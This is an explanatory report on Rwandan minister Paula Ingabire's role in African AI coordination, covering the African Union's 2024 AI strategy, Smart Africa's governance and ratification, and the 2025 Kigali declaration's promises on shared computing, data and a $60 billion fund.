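# Paula Ingabire and African coordination on AI: the African Union strategy, Smart Africa and the Kigali declaration

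## Who is Paula Ingabire, and how do the African Union and Smart Africa differ?

Paula Ingabire is a Rwandan technology official and politician who has been Rwanda's minister of information and communications technology (ICT) and innovation since October 2018. In that role, she takes part in joint work by African governments, which are trying to write similar rules on artificial intelligence, share computing power and data, and raise money together. The two most important organisations in this work are the African Union (AU) and Smart Africa. The AU is the continent's general political body and has 55 member states. Smart Africa is an alliance of about 40 African states, along with companies and international agencies, that promotes digital policy and projects. It is based in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, and is separate from the AU, although the AU has a seat on its board.

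The AU's main text on AI is the Continental AI Strategy of July 2024. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, or Kigali declaration, came out of a summit that Ingabire's ministry helped to organise in April 2025. The Africa AI Council, on which she sits, is an advisory body under Smart Africa. Much of the discussion around all three is about harmonisation, which means making national rules similar enough that a company can take a product or dataset that is lawful in one country into another without starting again. Two other recurring terms are compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI models, and data sovereignty, meaning a state's or a people's control over where data about them is stored and who profits from it.

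### Ingabire's career and Rwanda's own AI programme

Ingabire was born in Kenya in 1983. She earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Rwanda and a master's in engineering and management from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before entering government, she headed ICT at the Rwanda Development Board, the state agency that promotes investment, and then led Kigali Innovation City, a project to build a technology district in the capital. She also coordinated the creation of Smart Africa before she became a minister.

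President Paul Kagame appointed her to the cabinet on 18 October 2018, and she has kept the post through a change of prime minister in July 2025 and a reshuffle in June 2026. She was still minister on 21 October 2026, when she spoke at a meeting between Kagame and some 10,000 people in Kigali. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Use Social Media to Build Skills, ICT Minister Tells Youth* (2026) reports that she urged young people there to learn digital skills online because technology is changing how people work.

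Rwanda's government adopted a National AI Policy in 2023, a year before the AU's strategy, and Ingabire's ministry oversees the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. On 8 June 2026 a cabinet meeting under Kagame approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which allAfrica's *Rwanda: Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026) described as the country's first institution dedicated to AI. Its remit covers government services, research, skills, ethics and safety, industry, and better access to data and computing. Kagame filled three senior posts on 27 October, as allAfrica's *Rwanda: National AI Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026) reported. Olivier Twagirayezu, the chief operations officer, had directed the Scaling Hub and before that spent five years at Smart Africa. Jessica Ingabire (not the minister) became chief delivery officer, and Robert Kayinamura took charge of strategy and partnerships.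 The minister cautioned that being ready is not enough, a view Rwanda's New Times endorsed in an editorial, allAfrica's *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026).

### What the African Union can oblige a state to do

The AU's highest body is the Assembly, where heads of state and government meet. People Daily's *Burundi's president takes over as AU chair during Addis Ababa summit* (2026) reported that Évariste Ndayishimiye of Burundi became the union's chairperson for the year at the Assembly's February 2026 session in Addis Ababa. The Executive Council, which normally consists of foreign ministers, ranks below the Assembly. The Commission, chaired by Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, is the union's permanent administration and has commissioners for particular fields. The Pan-African Parliament can only advise and consult; CoinGeek's *GSMA, Pan-African Parliament partner to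 promote digitalization* noted that it cannot make binding laws. The AU therefore has no equivalent of the European Union's procedure, in which a parliament and a council of ministers pass an AI law that then applies in every member state.

The AU usually makes binding commitments through treaties, which take time. A government signs, its national institutions ratify, and it then deposits the papers with the union. The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), the agreement meant to create one African market, opened for signature in Kigali in March 2018, and 49 states had signed by that July. By the end of January 2019, nine had completed all three steps, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. The United Nations' economic commission for the continent, UNECA (2026), reports 49 ratifications as of July 2025.

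That treaty was popular, but states have been slower to join the AU's convention on cyber security and personal data protection, which is closer to AI. A status list from the African Union (2024) shows that Benin signed the convention in January 2015 but had still not ratified it by July 2024, and that Algeria had done neither. Angola ratified it in February 2020 and deposited its papers that May.

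A strategy does not go through these steps. The Executive Council adopted the AI strategy at its session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024, and no parliament had to approve it. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) "calls upon" member states to write national AI strategies and to make AI a national priority. In the foreword, Amani Abou-Zeid, then the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, urges governments to speed up its "domestication", meaning its translation into national policy. A government that does nothing is not breaking a treaty. The strategy has more force for the Commission, the union's own staff, which received a list of tasks beginning with a five-year implementation plan. A minister such as Ingabire can cite the strategy at home or in negotiations with neighbours, but she cannot enforce it against them.

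### Ingabire's connection with the strategy

There is no evidence that Ingabire drafted the strategy. The African Union credits Abou-Zeid in the acknowledgements with leading the work and Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer at the Commission, with coordinating the technical team. It also names several dozen other contributors from AU agencies, UNESCO, the African Development Bank and the regional economic communities, which are blocs of neighbouring states, such as the East African Community, that can set common policy. The list does not include Ingabire, but it does include Olivier Gakwaya of Smart Africa, so the alliance she helped to create contributed to the text.

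The union also thanks unnamed experts from member states, who may include Rwandan officials. ICT ministers considered the draft in June 2024, a month before the Executive Council adopted it. Ingabire's office would have entitled her to take part in that meeting, but that does not show that she attended or changed anything. Her job, however, clearly ties her to the strategy, because she runs the ministry responsible for AI in one of the 55 states to which the union addressed it.

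### How Smart Africa works

Smart Africa began at the Transform Africa summit, held in Kigali from 28 to 31 October 2013. Seven heads of state adopted a manifesto there; VC4A's *Smart Africa* lists them as the leaders of Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso. They promised to put ICT at the centre of their development plans, widen access to broadband, use technology to make government more accountable, give the private sector priority and apply ICT to sustainable development. In January 2014 the AU's Assembly endorsed the manifesto. Brookings' *Why Smart Africa is smart policy* described the endorsement as extending the manifesto from seven countries to the whole continent. It did so, but it did not make every AU state a member of Smart Africa. The alliance had 37 member states in 2023, and CIO Africa's *Smart Africa, Certa Foundation Sign MoU* put the total at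 42, with more than 50 partners from business and development agencies.

A founding agreement dated 10 November 2021 sets out Smart Africa's rules (Smart Africa, 2021). The board is the supreme body. Its members are the member states' heads of state and government, the AU commissioner responsible for digital affairs, the secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecoms) and one representative of each company in the top, "Platinum" tier of paying members. Only the states can vote. Kagame was chair in November 2025, when the board set up the AI council, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

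A steering committee below the board prepares the board's business and recommends projects. Its members include companies and ICT ministers, and Ingabire has a seat by virtue of her office. Each Platinum company has one vote on the committee, the same as each state. The AU, whose members are all states, has no comparable arrangement.

ICT ministers also meet as a separate council, where each country has one vote. It is the only body in the alliance that may decide questions of national sovereignty. Ingabire does not lead the council. The ministers elected Zimbabwe's Tatenda Mavetera as chair at its eighth session, in Kigali, according to Zhakata's *Mavetera elected to lead Africa's ICT ministers*. Africa News Agency's *Digital* dates the meeting to 24 March 2025, but Zhakata says it took place on a Tuesday, and 24 March fell on a Tuesday in 2026, not 2025. Only 19 of the 42 countries sent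 anyone, and 13 of those sent a minister.

A secretariat in Kigali does the daily work under Lacina Koné, the director general and chief executive, who was still in the post in October 2026. Rwanda has a strong position because it hosts the secretariat, its president has chaired the board and its ICT minister was present when Smart Africa was created. The agreement offers some protection against too much influence by the host. Koné and the staff may not take instructions from any government, and the member states can vote to move the headquarters.

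The two organisations overlap deliberately. The AU Commission is a permanent member of Smart Africa, and according to the African Union, Abou-Zeid once opened a meeting of the alliance's steering committee by appealing for digital programmes to be harmonised across the continent. But the AU does not direct the alliance, and 13 of the AU's 55 member states do not belong to it.

### Why ratification matters

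For its first ten years Smart Africa had a weak legal basis. In May 2023, after the Rwandan parliament voted to ratify the alliance's founding agreement, Ingabire discussed the problem with Akim Benamara in the interview *Harmonized Regulations and Policies Key to Innovation and Growth in Africa*. She said the alliance had started from a host-country agreement signed by the Rwandan government and needed something more formal as it grew. Such an agreement usually covers a secretariat's offices, tax exemption and legal immunity. It sets out how Rwanda treats the organisation but cannot determine what other countries, such as Kenya or Gabon, owe it.

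The 2021 agreement was meant to fill that gap. It needed five ratifications to take effect, and Rwanda's was the fifth. In a release carried by Realnews' *5 Heads of States including a King, 44 ministers and around 4000* (2023), Smart Africa announced that the agreement was in force and that the alliance therefore qualified as an international organisation.

States that join under the agreement take on duties, mostly towards the organisation itself. They pay annual dues, and under Smart Africa's terms a government two years in arrears loses its vote. The board can also restrict a member's access to funding, and leaving takes a year's notice. The policy commitment is much looser. Members promise to carry out the board's decisions in good faith, but they keep their sovereignty over whether those decisions apply at home, and the alliance may not interfere in their domestic affairs. It is hard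 to see how the board could enforce the promise against a government that invoked its sovereignty. Ratification gives Smart Africa a firmer legal existence and a claim on its members' dues, but no power over their AI laws.

Ingabire said in May 2023 that "about five" states had ratified, and she hoped that every member, old and new, would follow. Benin's National Assembly voted for ratification on 23 January 2024, according to Ecofin Agency's *Benin joins Smart Africa Alliance to boost digital transformation*, which suggests a total of at least six. The total for December 2026 may well be higher, but no reliable current count has been found.

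The gap between six and 42 is a little awkward for the alliance. Existing members had one year from the agreement's entry into force to join under the new terms, and that year ended in 2024. An African state that has not ratified can ask the board for permission to take part in activities, but this is a lesser status than membership. Many governments may have joined since then without attracting notice, possibly by a simpler procedure than a parliamentary vote, because the agreement counts both states that "ratified" and states that "acceded" as members. Or the alliance may not have enforced its deadline.

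Smart Africa works through projects that governments choose to join. In October 2026 Benin, Ghana and Rwanda made a first technical connection to its data exchange, which lets one country check a traveller's identity against another's records, for example at an airport gate. Each state keeps its own database. Koné presented this as a principle, telling Xinhua that "integration does not mean surrendering sovereignty" (*Benin, Ghana, Rwanda advance cross-border digital ID pilot*, 2026).

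## What does the African Union's AI strategy ask of states, and why does Ingabire want common rules?

The AU took five years to produce the Continental AI Strategy, though it did most of the drafting in the last few months. African ICT ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, in 2019 and asked member states to form a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African position, a training framework for the continent and a think tank that would recommend joint projects. Egypt chaired the group, which did not meet until February 2021, according to *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025).

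The working group made little more public. In May 2022 it emerged that the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and the union's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies were also drafting a strategy. Yilma and Wodajo could not tell whether this work was part of the process the ministers had begun or separate from it. In February 2025 the agency released its own AI roadmap, which it described as a "complementary resource" to the strategy the AU had by then adopted.

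In November 2023 the ministers approved an outline of the strategy, and the Executive Council then told the Commission to speed up work on the full version. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024, and the Council adopted the strategy in Accra three months later.

The African Union prepared the strategy quickly because governments at the United Nations were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that they adopted that September. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who then chaired the African Union Commission, told the Executive Council that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those talks. But the strategy also includes a work programme to 2030 with a review midway, which a negotiating brief would not need, so Yilma and Wodajo go too far when they conclude that it "can hardly be taken as an AI governance instrument".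 The haste shows in the strategy's summary, which lists five focus areas while the main text lists six.

### What the AU asks for

The five areas in the summary are using AI for development, reducing its risks, building capabilities (electricity, broadband, computing, data and skills), cooperating across borders, and attracting investment. A sixth area is governance and regulation. The African Union sets out fifteen areas of action under these headings. It ranks agriculture, health and education as the top three sectors for AI, and it wants African developers to work on African problems first.

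The African Union asks governments to start by enforcing their existing laws on data protection, consumer rights, competition and cyber security. They should then look for gaps in areas such as protection for gig workers, standards for public bodies that buy AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. The AU also asks them to set up independent oversight bodies where people can seek redress, and to keep public registers of the AI systems in use, the people those systems may affect and any incidents. It wants governments to train and retain specialists, and to raise money at home.

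Besides the implementation plan, the AU wants the Commission to research AI's risks to African societies, hold an annual conference on AI safety and security, set up an expert group on AI and peace, and find new sources of finance. The strategy also provides for model AI laws that states can adapt, a continental instrument on moving data across borders, and harmonised rules on tax, intellectual property and market access for startups. The model laws come closest to a common African AI law, but governments would not have to adopt them.

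Regional economic communities have a smaller role. They are meant to help governments find gaps in their laws, encourage investment in their own regions and train their staff. The AU wants AI regulation at regional as well as national level, but it does not say who should write it.

The timetable has two phases. In the first, covering 2025 and 2026, governments and the Commission were to write national strategies, create governance frameworks, raise funds and set up an advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028.

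### Which risks the strategy covers

The African Union sorts the risks of AI into four groups. The environmental risks are electricity use, electronic waste and the water that data centres need for cooling, a particular worry in dry regions. The second group covers bias and loss of privacy. The third group, "structural" risks, covers job losses, wider gaps between men and women, violations of intellectual property, and a divide between people with and without access to AI. The fourth covers risks to African values, including disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

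This is a good list of harms that people can already observe. The AU acknowledges that nobody has a good understanding of AI's effects on jobs in Africa, and it proposes research and retraining rather than any particular protection for workers. It is more specific about exclusion, calling for AI tools in local languages, products for people with disabilities, and impact assessments before and after a system goes into use.

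The strategy gives advanced AI much less attention. The AU explains safety mainly as security, meaning that unauthorised people cannot get into a system, data does not leak, and operators find and contain breaches quickly. This leaves out AI that, without any breach, behaves in ways its developers did not intend and cannot easily stop. The strategy does cover AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, and it describes one way a war might start: an AI system wrongly predicts an attack, a government raises its military readiness, its rival does the same, and each side has more reason to expect an attack.

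The AU recommends that its Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on "existential risks", but it does not set out what African governments should do about such risks themselves. The most relevant proposal is an independent AI Ethics Board, which would review applications from research groups that want to build new, large-scale systems with significant effects on African societies. The board could in principle stop a dangerous project before it began. But the AU does not say how large a system must be to need review or what happens to a group that never applies, and the companies building the most powerful models are mostly outside Africa.

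### The record on data rules

African governments have tried to harmonise digital law before. The 2014 Malabo Convention was meant to give the whole continent one set of basic rules on cyber security, personal data protection and electronic commerce. States have been slow to join, and it took effect only in June 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, judge that its influence has been limited.

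Before the convention took effect, many governments wrote their own data laws and, as Yilma and Wodajo point out, based them on European models. In 2022 the AU took a softer approach with its Data Policy Framework, which advises states on how to protect personal data while making other data easier to share. The AI strategy relies on both the convention and the framework, and the AU wants its planned instrument on data transfers to be consistent with them.

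### Ingabire's argument

Ingabire made her case for common rules in her interview with Benamara in May 2023, a few weeks before the Malabo Convention took effect. It runs as follows:

1. Africa has 54 countries, each with its own regulations and policies. (The AU counts 55 members because it includes the Sahrawi Republic, which is not a UN member.)
2. The AfCFTA has brought these countries into one market.
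3. A startup that wants to grow across that market may still have to deal with "more than 20 types of regulations".
4. Technology keeps changing, so companies and governments also have to keep up with new developments.
5. Governments should therefore harmonise their rules, so that companies can innovate and expand in a uniform environment.

Ingabire did not spell out that much of the cost of following a country's rules is fixed, but her argument depends on it. A startup with 200 customers in Ghana needs roughly the same legal advice on Ghanaian data law as a company with two million. Separate rules therefore hurt small African firms more than large foreign ones, which makes her case stronger than she made it sound.

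The second premise is too generous, because not every country has ratified the AfCFTA and signing a treaty does not by itself create a working market. This probably strengthens her case for common rules, since differing national rules are one reason the single market exists more on paper than in practice. She gave no source for the figure of 20, but some business people describe the same problem. allAfrica reported that at the Kigali summit in April 2025, Kate Kallot, who runs the Nairobi data company AminiTech, called on African governments to deal with regulatory instability and complained that registering patents is difficult.

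Ingabire was talking about ICT rules in general, and she does not appear to have since made the same case for AI law specifically. Her argument applies fairly well to rules on data, which AI companies need to move between countries. It applies less well to questions such as whether the police may use facial recognition, because governments disagree about those for political reasons and are unlikely to change their positions to reduce startups' legal costs.

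Suppose 54 countries settled the rules for data transfers pair by pair. Each would have 53 partners, and each arrangement would cover two countries, so they would need 54 × 53 / 2 = 1,431 arrangements. One common framework could replace them all. This is an illustration, not a description of how governments actually negotiate.

That total overstates the benefit of a common framework a little. A company that operates in five countries needs only ten of those arrangements, and a framework helps only between countries that join it. If 15 countries joined, as many as had ratified the Malabo Convention when it took effect, they would cover 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, or about 7% of the total. If half of the 54 joined, they would still cover only about a quarter. Most of the benefit comes only once nearly every country has joined, which the AU has found very hard to achieve.

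### Her case for sandboxes

By 2025 Ingabire was talking directly about AI, but her focus was how Rwanda regulates it. She told the Kigali summit that innovation and regulation must co-exist and that Rwanda had issued guidelines for the ethical use of AI. "We created regulatory sandboxes to test and learn while we are deploying these solutions," she said, according to allAfrica. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a new product before the full rules apply to it. The AU also recommends sandboxes, with limits on where or how long a trial can run.

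This approach is attractive because it lets officials watch a product in use before they decide what the law should require. David Kanamugire, who heads Rwanda's cyber security authority, described a similar approach at the summit. Amutorine reports in *Reflections from Kigali* that Rwanda weighs a product's economic viability and social impact instead of applying rigid laws, and uses data protection assessments and repeated feedback.

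Sandboxes are in slight tension with Ingabire's earlier argument for common rules. A company that completes a trial in Kigali has satisfied only Rwandan officials. If every country ran its own sandbox, a startup could face dozens of trials as well as dozens of laws. Sandboxes would help harmonisation if governments accepted each other's results, or at least used them to write similar rules. The AU asks states to share their experience of running sandboxes, which is a start, but it does not ask them to recognise each other's trials.

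### Objections to common rules

The most serious objection is that common rules achieve little where nobody enforces them. Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u point out in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that many African countries have data protection laws but no regulator, or one without the resources to do its job. They fear the same will happen with AI laws. This matters especially for harmonisation, because a country with a working regulator has little reason to let its patients' records go to a neighbour that has copied its statute but employs no one to apply it.

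Supporters of common rules can reply that weak states have the most to gain from them. A government that cannot afford a team of AI lawyers could adopt a model law or rely on a regional body for technical checks. The AU also promises to adapt its help to each country's circumstances. This reply is reasonable, but such support requires money and institutions, so it is harder to provide than harmonised legal wording.

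Critics also worry about where the common rules would come from. Kenya's and Ethiopia's AI bills both follow the European Union's approach, which bans uses that pose an "unacceptable" risk and sets requirements for others. Yilma and Mutung'u object that this approach was designed for mature markets, well-funded regulators and people who know their rights, though they do not think it is bad in itself. Yilma and Wodajo hold the AU partly responsible, because its strategy points African lawmakers to foreign examples, including a Canadian bill that had not become law and a British AI "regulation" that the UK had not formally introduced.

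Copying does produce a kind of harmonisation, since a startup will find similar rules in Kenya and Ethiopia if both borrow from the EU. By Ingabire's argument that is a success, because her concern is what different rules cost companies. The largest gap in her case is that she didn't say in the interview what the common rules should contain. Model laws that the Commission wrote with African regulators might meet both concerns, if governments used them.

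Common rules could also be weak, because if dozens of governments must agree, they may settle for whatever the least willing will accept. They could treat the agreed rules as a minimum and let any country go further, but then rules would again differ between countries. Countries also want different things from AI policy. Akana and King'ori note that Benin mostly plans to update its existing institutions, while Rwanda's policy extends to construction, banking and online commerce. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, adds in *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy* that the AU has made the problem worse by issuing several overlapping documents. Governments can pick different priorities from them, or give up and follow the EU.

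Amutorine quotes Smart Africa's Lacina Koné as saying in Kigali that the aim is "not about one size fits all—but every size fitting together". On this view, countries keep their own laws and make them compatible. That is more realistic than identical laws in 54 countries, but it falls short of the "uniform environment" Ingabire described, and companies would still need to know where the laws differ.

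### Progress on national and regional rules

When the AU adopted its strategy in July 2024, it counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. By June 2026, Yilma and Mutung'u counted "over a dozen" that had adopted some form of national AI policy since Mauritius did so first in 2018. The two counts may use different definitions, but the number has clearly grown. It is still far short of the AU's 55 member states, and the strategy's first phase is nearly over. The AU's strategy also can't explain all of the adoption, since the first six countries acted before it existed.

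Legislation is further behind. Kenya and Ethiopia have draft AI laws, and Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria are considering them. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner and an advisory committee.

Regional organisations have been busier in 2026, though some headlines overstate their activity. In July, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* on an initiative that the advocacy organisation Niyel led and announced on the sidelines of a UN meeting on AI. There is no confirmation that any of the six governments formally adopted the framework, so it is safer to treat it as a civil society proposal.

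The same month, the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) began consultations on national AI strategies across its 21 member states, starting with Kenya and Zambia. Its stated goal is to harmonise "policies, standards and regulations" (Whitehead, 2026, *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*). The International Organisation of La Francophonie, which brings together French-speaking countries, then held its first forum on digital governance in Geneva. *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum* (Whitehead, 2026) described francophone Africa as building a "fourth AI rulebook".

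This could bring the continent closer to common rules, because a few regional blocs can agree more easily than 54 governments. Claver Gatete, who heads UNECA, told the Kigali summit that his organisation was working with the AU Commission on a plan for data, broadband and cyber security that would go region by region before it covered the continent, according to allAfrica. But the blocs overlap. Rwanda and Kenya belong to both COMESA and the East African Community, and Rwanda is also in La Francophonie. If these organisations write different rules, a company in Kigali may have more rules to comply with than before.

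Among regional bodies, the East African Community matters most for Ingabire's own country, Rwanda. In the autumn its ministers approved an introductory AI course for university students in every subject, but they directed member states only to "consider" adding it to degree programmes, according to The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026). Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026) reported that a draft AI strategy for the whole community was before ministers by 17 November.

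## What did the 2025 Kigali declaration promise on computing, data and money, and what has followed?

African states published the Kigali declaration on 4 April 2025, at the end of the two-day Global AI Summit on Africa. They promised to build shared computing power and open up more of their data, and they announced a $60 billion fund to help pay for AI.

Ingabire's ministry hosted the summit with Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda), a technology policy centre, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) reports more than 2,000 delegates, over 1,000 of them from abroad. The programme listed Ingabire on a panel about Africa's AI opportunity with Nigeria's technology minister, Bosun Tijani, and the head of the African Continental Free Trade Area secretariat, Wamkele Mene. She was also scheduled to give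 opening remarks for a session with Kagame, Togo's Faure Gnassingbé and the chairperson of the AU Commission.

The New Times reported that Crystal Rugege, who runs the centre, presented the declaration. According to TechArena (2025), her staff had facilitated the text with Smart Africa and Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, and the Gates Foundation supported the launch. Ingabire was therefore one of the hosts, but it is unclear whether she wrote any of the declaration.

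### Which states signed

AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the published text, which lists 54 signatories: 52 states, the AU and Smart Africa. Of the AU's 55 members, only the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic are not listed.

Many accounts misreport who signed the declaration. Werner (2025), in *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund*, wrote that all 55 members had endorsed it. Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa's savior*, put the number at 49, and News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) named the DRC as a signatory. The list of signatories is better evidence than these accounts, although it names only the countries, not the ministers or officials who signed for them.

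No public explanation for the absences has emerged. The obvious guess for the DRC is its conflict with Rwanda at the time. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy researcher who attended, thought the conflict had also kept away European and North American development agencies, which matters because the fund needs outside donors. Tanzania's absence is harder to explain, because its education minister was listed as a speaker at the summit. Perhaps nobody in its delegation had authority to sign.

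### What the signatories promised

The declaration is five pages long, including the French version, according to the law firm Deneys. It has no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties. Most of the promises begin "We shall", so they commit the signatories as a group rather than any particular government.

On computing, the signatories promised to deploy "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for every region of the continent. They also promised to build regional data centres linked by a fast network, and to give universities, research centres and startups affordable access to powerful computers. They did not say how many centres they would build or where, who would own them, or what price would count as affordable. The $60 billion fund is supposed to invest in infrastructure, so governments presumably expected it to cover much of the cost.

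On data, they promised a framework for open African datasets and open AI models, mainly in health, agriculture, education and climate. They would agree on common formats and encryption standards while following national data protection laws and the AU's Data Policy Framework. This is cheaper than building data centres, and a government could start on its own. But the text again has no budget or date, and nobody is responsible for running the framework.

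Open data and data sovereignty can conflict. If Rwanda published crop photographs for anyone to use, a company in California could train a product on them and sell it to Rwandan farmers. The signatories want African data to bring "equitable benefits", but they do not explain how. They could charge large foreign companies for a licence, but then the data would not be open in the usual sense. Chenayi Mutambasere, a development economist, wanted regulators to go further, and told African Business (*Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*, 2025) that Africa urgently needed a comprehensive framework that treats data as an economic asset.

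The promise about money is the vaguest. The text reads "A $60 billion Africa AI Fund will be established", without specifying who will establish it. Governments, companies and philanthropists are meant to contribute, but their shares are not stated. The fund would invest in infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research. According to The New Times, Rugege spoke of "ambitions" to raise the money, which is a more accurate description than the headlines about a $60 billion pledge.

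If the 52 states split the $60 billion equally, each would owe about $1.15 billion, but no state has agreed to that. The full sum is also less than one year's gap in funding for African infrastructure of all kinds, which News Ghana puts at $68 billion to $100 billion.

### How shared computing would work

Developers train AI models on specialised chips called GPUs (graphics processing units), often hundreds or thousands at a time. In a shared system, several governments would pay for a regional centre full of these chips. A researcher in Kigali or Lomé would apply for time, send code and data over the network, and get back a trained model.

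The declaration does not set out who gets to use the chips and when, so the governments would have to decide. They could divide the time according to what each country paid, which would encourage contributions but leave poor countries with little. Or a panel could choose the best projects, which would favour countries with strong universities. A mixture seems most workable, with a guaranteed minimum for each member and a competition for the rest.

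Small states have good reason to pool their computing. Suppose ten countries each buy 100 GPUs, and a researcher in one of them has a job that needs 1,000 GPUs for a week. The job would take at least ten weeks on the national machine, if it ran at all, but one week on a pooled machine with 1,000 GPUs. Each country's equal share of the pooled machine would be 5.2 weeks a year, which is the same amount of computing as 100 GPUs running all year. But large jobs would finish sooner, countries could use time that others leave idle, and the group would need one team of engineers instead of ten.

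Most of this benefit depends on putting the chips in one place. Chips constantly exchange results during training, and they spend much of their time waiting if the connections between countries are slow. A network of ten small centres can handle many small jobs but is a poor substitute for one large centre. Governments may find this difficult, because many want to host a centre and the declaration promises infrastructure for every region. Fewer, larger centres would be better value, but most countries would then depend on a neighbour.

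Depending on a neighbour has its own problems. In *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* (2025), Maxwell Gomera of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) described a Rwandan financial startup that cannot access its own customer data because the servers are in Kenya or South Africa. Gomera suggested "digital embassies", protected zones that would leave African companies in control of their data. A regional centre could use a similar arrangement, with each country's law governing its own data inside the host's building. That would require a lot of trust, and it is hard to imagine the DRC sending hospital records to a centre in Rwanda while the two are in conflict.

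Nigeria, one of the continent's largest economies, has taken up the idea. In October 2026 it proposed that African countries pool their computing so that researchers could do large-scale work that none of them could manage alone (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). Kashifu Inuwa, the head of its information technology agency, has pointed to Europe's jointly developed supercomputers as a model, according to Tech Economy. The plan is serious but remains a proposal.

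### Electricity, chips and foreign suppliers

Africa has a shortage of computing power that chips alone would not fix. It has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and CIPESA's *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* reports that only 5% of the continent's AI specialists can get the computing they need for complex work.

Electricity may be the hardest constraint. *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026) reports an estimate by Boyd Chislett of Cassava Technologies, an African data centre company, that 40,000 GPUs need more than 100 megawatts. That is about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, presumably including cooling and other equipment. Chislett's company sells data centre services, so he has an interest in more construction, but it also has to pay for the electricity.

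Some 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity, according to News Ghana, and Gomera compares the electricity use of one mid-sized data centre to that of 50,000 homes. Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk, told African Business that Africa should deal with basic infrastructure before making grand plans for AI. Work on infrastructure and AI can sometimes support each other. A data centre that buys power all day may make a new power station worth building, and Okolo argues that spending on electricity and telecoms would help people even if the AI boom ended. But this works only if the new supply also reaches homes and other businesses.

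In 2024 the Emirati company G42 and Microsoft announced an investment of more than $1 billion in Kenya, including a data centre running on geothermal power at Olkaria. By June 2026 the plan had run into problems with power supply and government policy, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges on Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). The experts in that article preferred smaller local centres. These are suitable for running finished models, which usually takes far fewer chips at once than training a large one, but they lose much of the advantage of pooling.

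Cassava has made more visible progress. Shortly before the Kigali summit, its founder, Strive Masiyiwa, announced a partnership with the US chipmaker Nvidia. Cassava planned to install Nvidia's equipment in South Africa by June 2025, then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. In November 2026 Chislett said a 2,000-GPU site had recently launched in Cape Town, and Tredger quotes him as saying "that's not enough". If this was the site planned for June 2025, it opened late.

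The Cape Town site is an investment by the company Cassava. The Africa AI Fund did not buy the chips, and the declaration's signatories do not own them. African researchers may still benefit, but Cassava decides who can use the site and at what price, unless governments negotiate terms or buy computing time there.

Cassava also depends on Nvidia's chips, which are subject to American export rules. A "sovereign" data centre can give an African government control over the building and the data in it, but not over the supply of new chips. According to Tech Digest, Inuwa warned at a 2026 technology fair in Morocco that relying on foreign-controlled systems leaves Africa open to disruption. Local data centres would reduce that risk but not remove it.

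### Ingabire's own plans

At the summit, Ingabire said that Africa would be "an active participant" in AI, according to Sarah's Newsletter's *Africa's Global AI Moment*. Her reported remarks do not include an argument for shared computing or a pooled fund. It was Kagame who told the opening session that Africa needed strong infrastructure, according to Ochieng (2025) in *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*. The best evidence that Ingabire supported shared computing and a pooled fund is indirect. Her ministry hosted the summit, and her government signed the declaration.

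She was more specific about data. On 28 March 2025, in an online discussion that The New Times hosted, she said Rwanda had collected a lot of data by moving government services online and next had to decide which of it to open to researchers, students and businesses.

She also announced an "AI Maturity Index" to measure how ready Rwanda was to use AI. Her government would rank its own institutions, partly on the state of their data, and draw up a plan for improving them. She wanted to do this "together with different African countries" through the AU, Smart Africa and other bodies.

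A common index was a sensible idea because it could show which countries had usable health records or reliable power, and so where a shared centre would do most good. Gomera complained a few days after the summit that policymakers had no reliable measures of this kind. But the declaration, which came out a week after Ingabire's announcement, does not mention the index, and it is unclear whether Rwanda or its partners ever completed it.

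### The money so far

In January 2026 News Ghana described the $60 billion fund as "largely on paper". It still had no funding formula or public timetable, and nobody had said how governments, development banks and private investors would divide the cost. Besides its error about the DRC, the article wrongly treats the membership of the Africa AI Council as unsettled, two months after Smart Africa had named the members. But its account of the fund is consistent with the declaration, and no payment into the fund seems to have been made public since.

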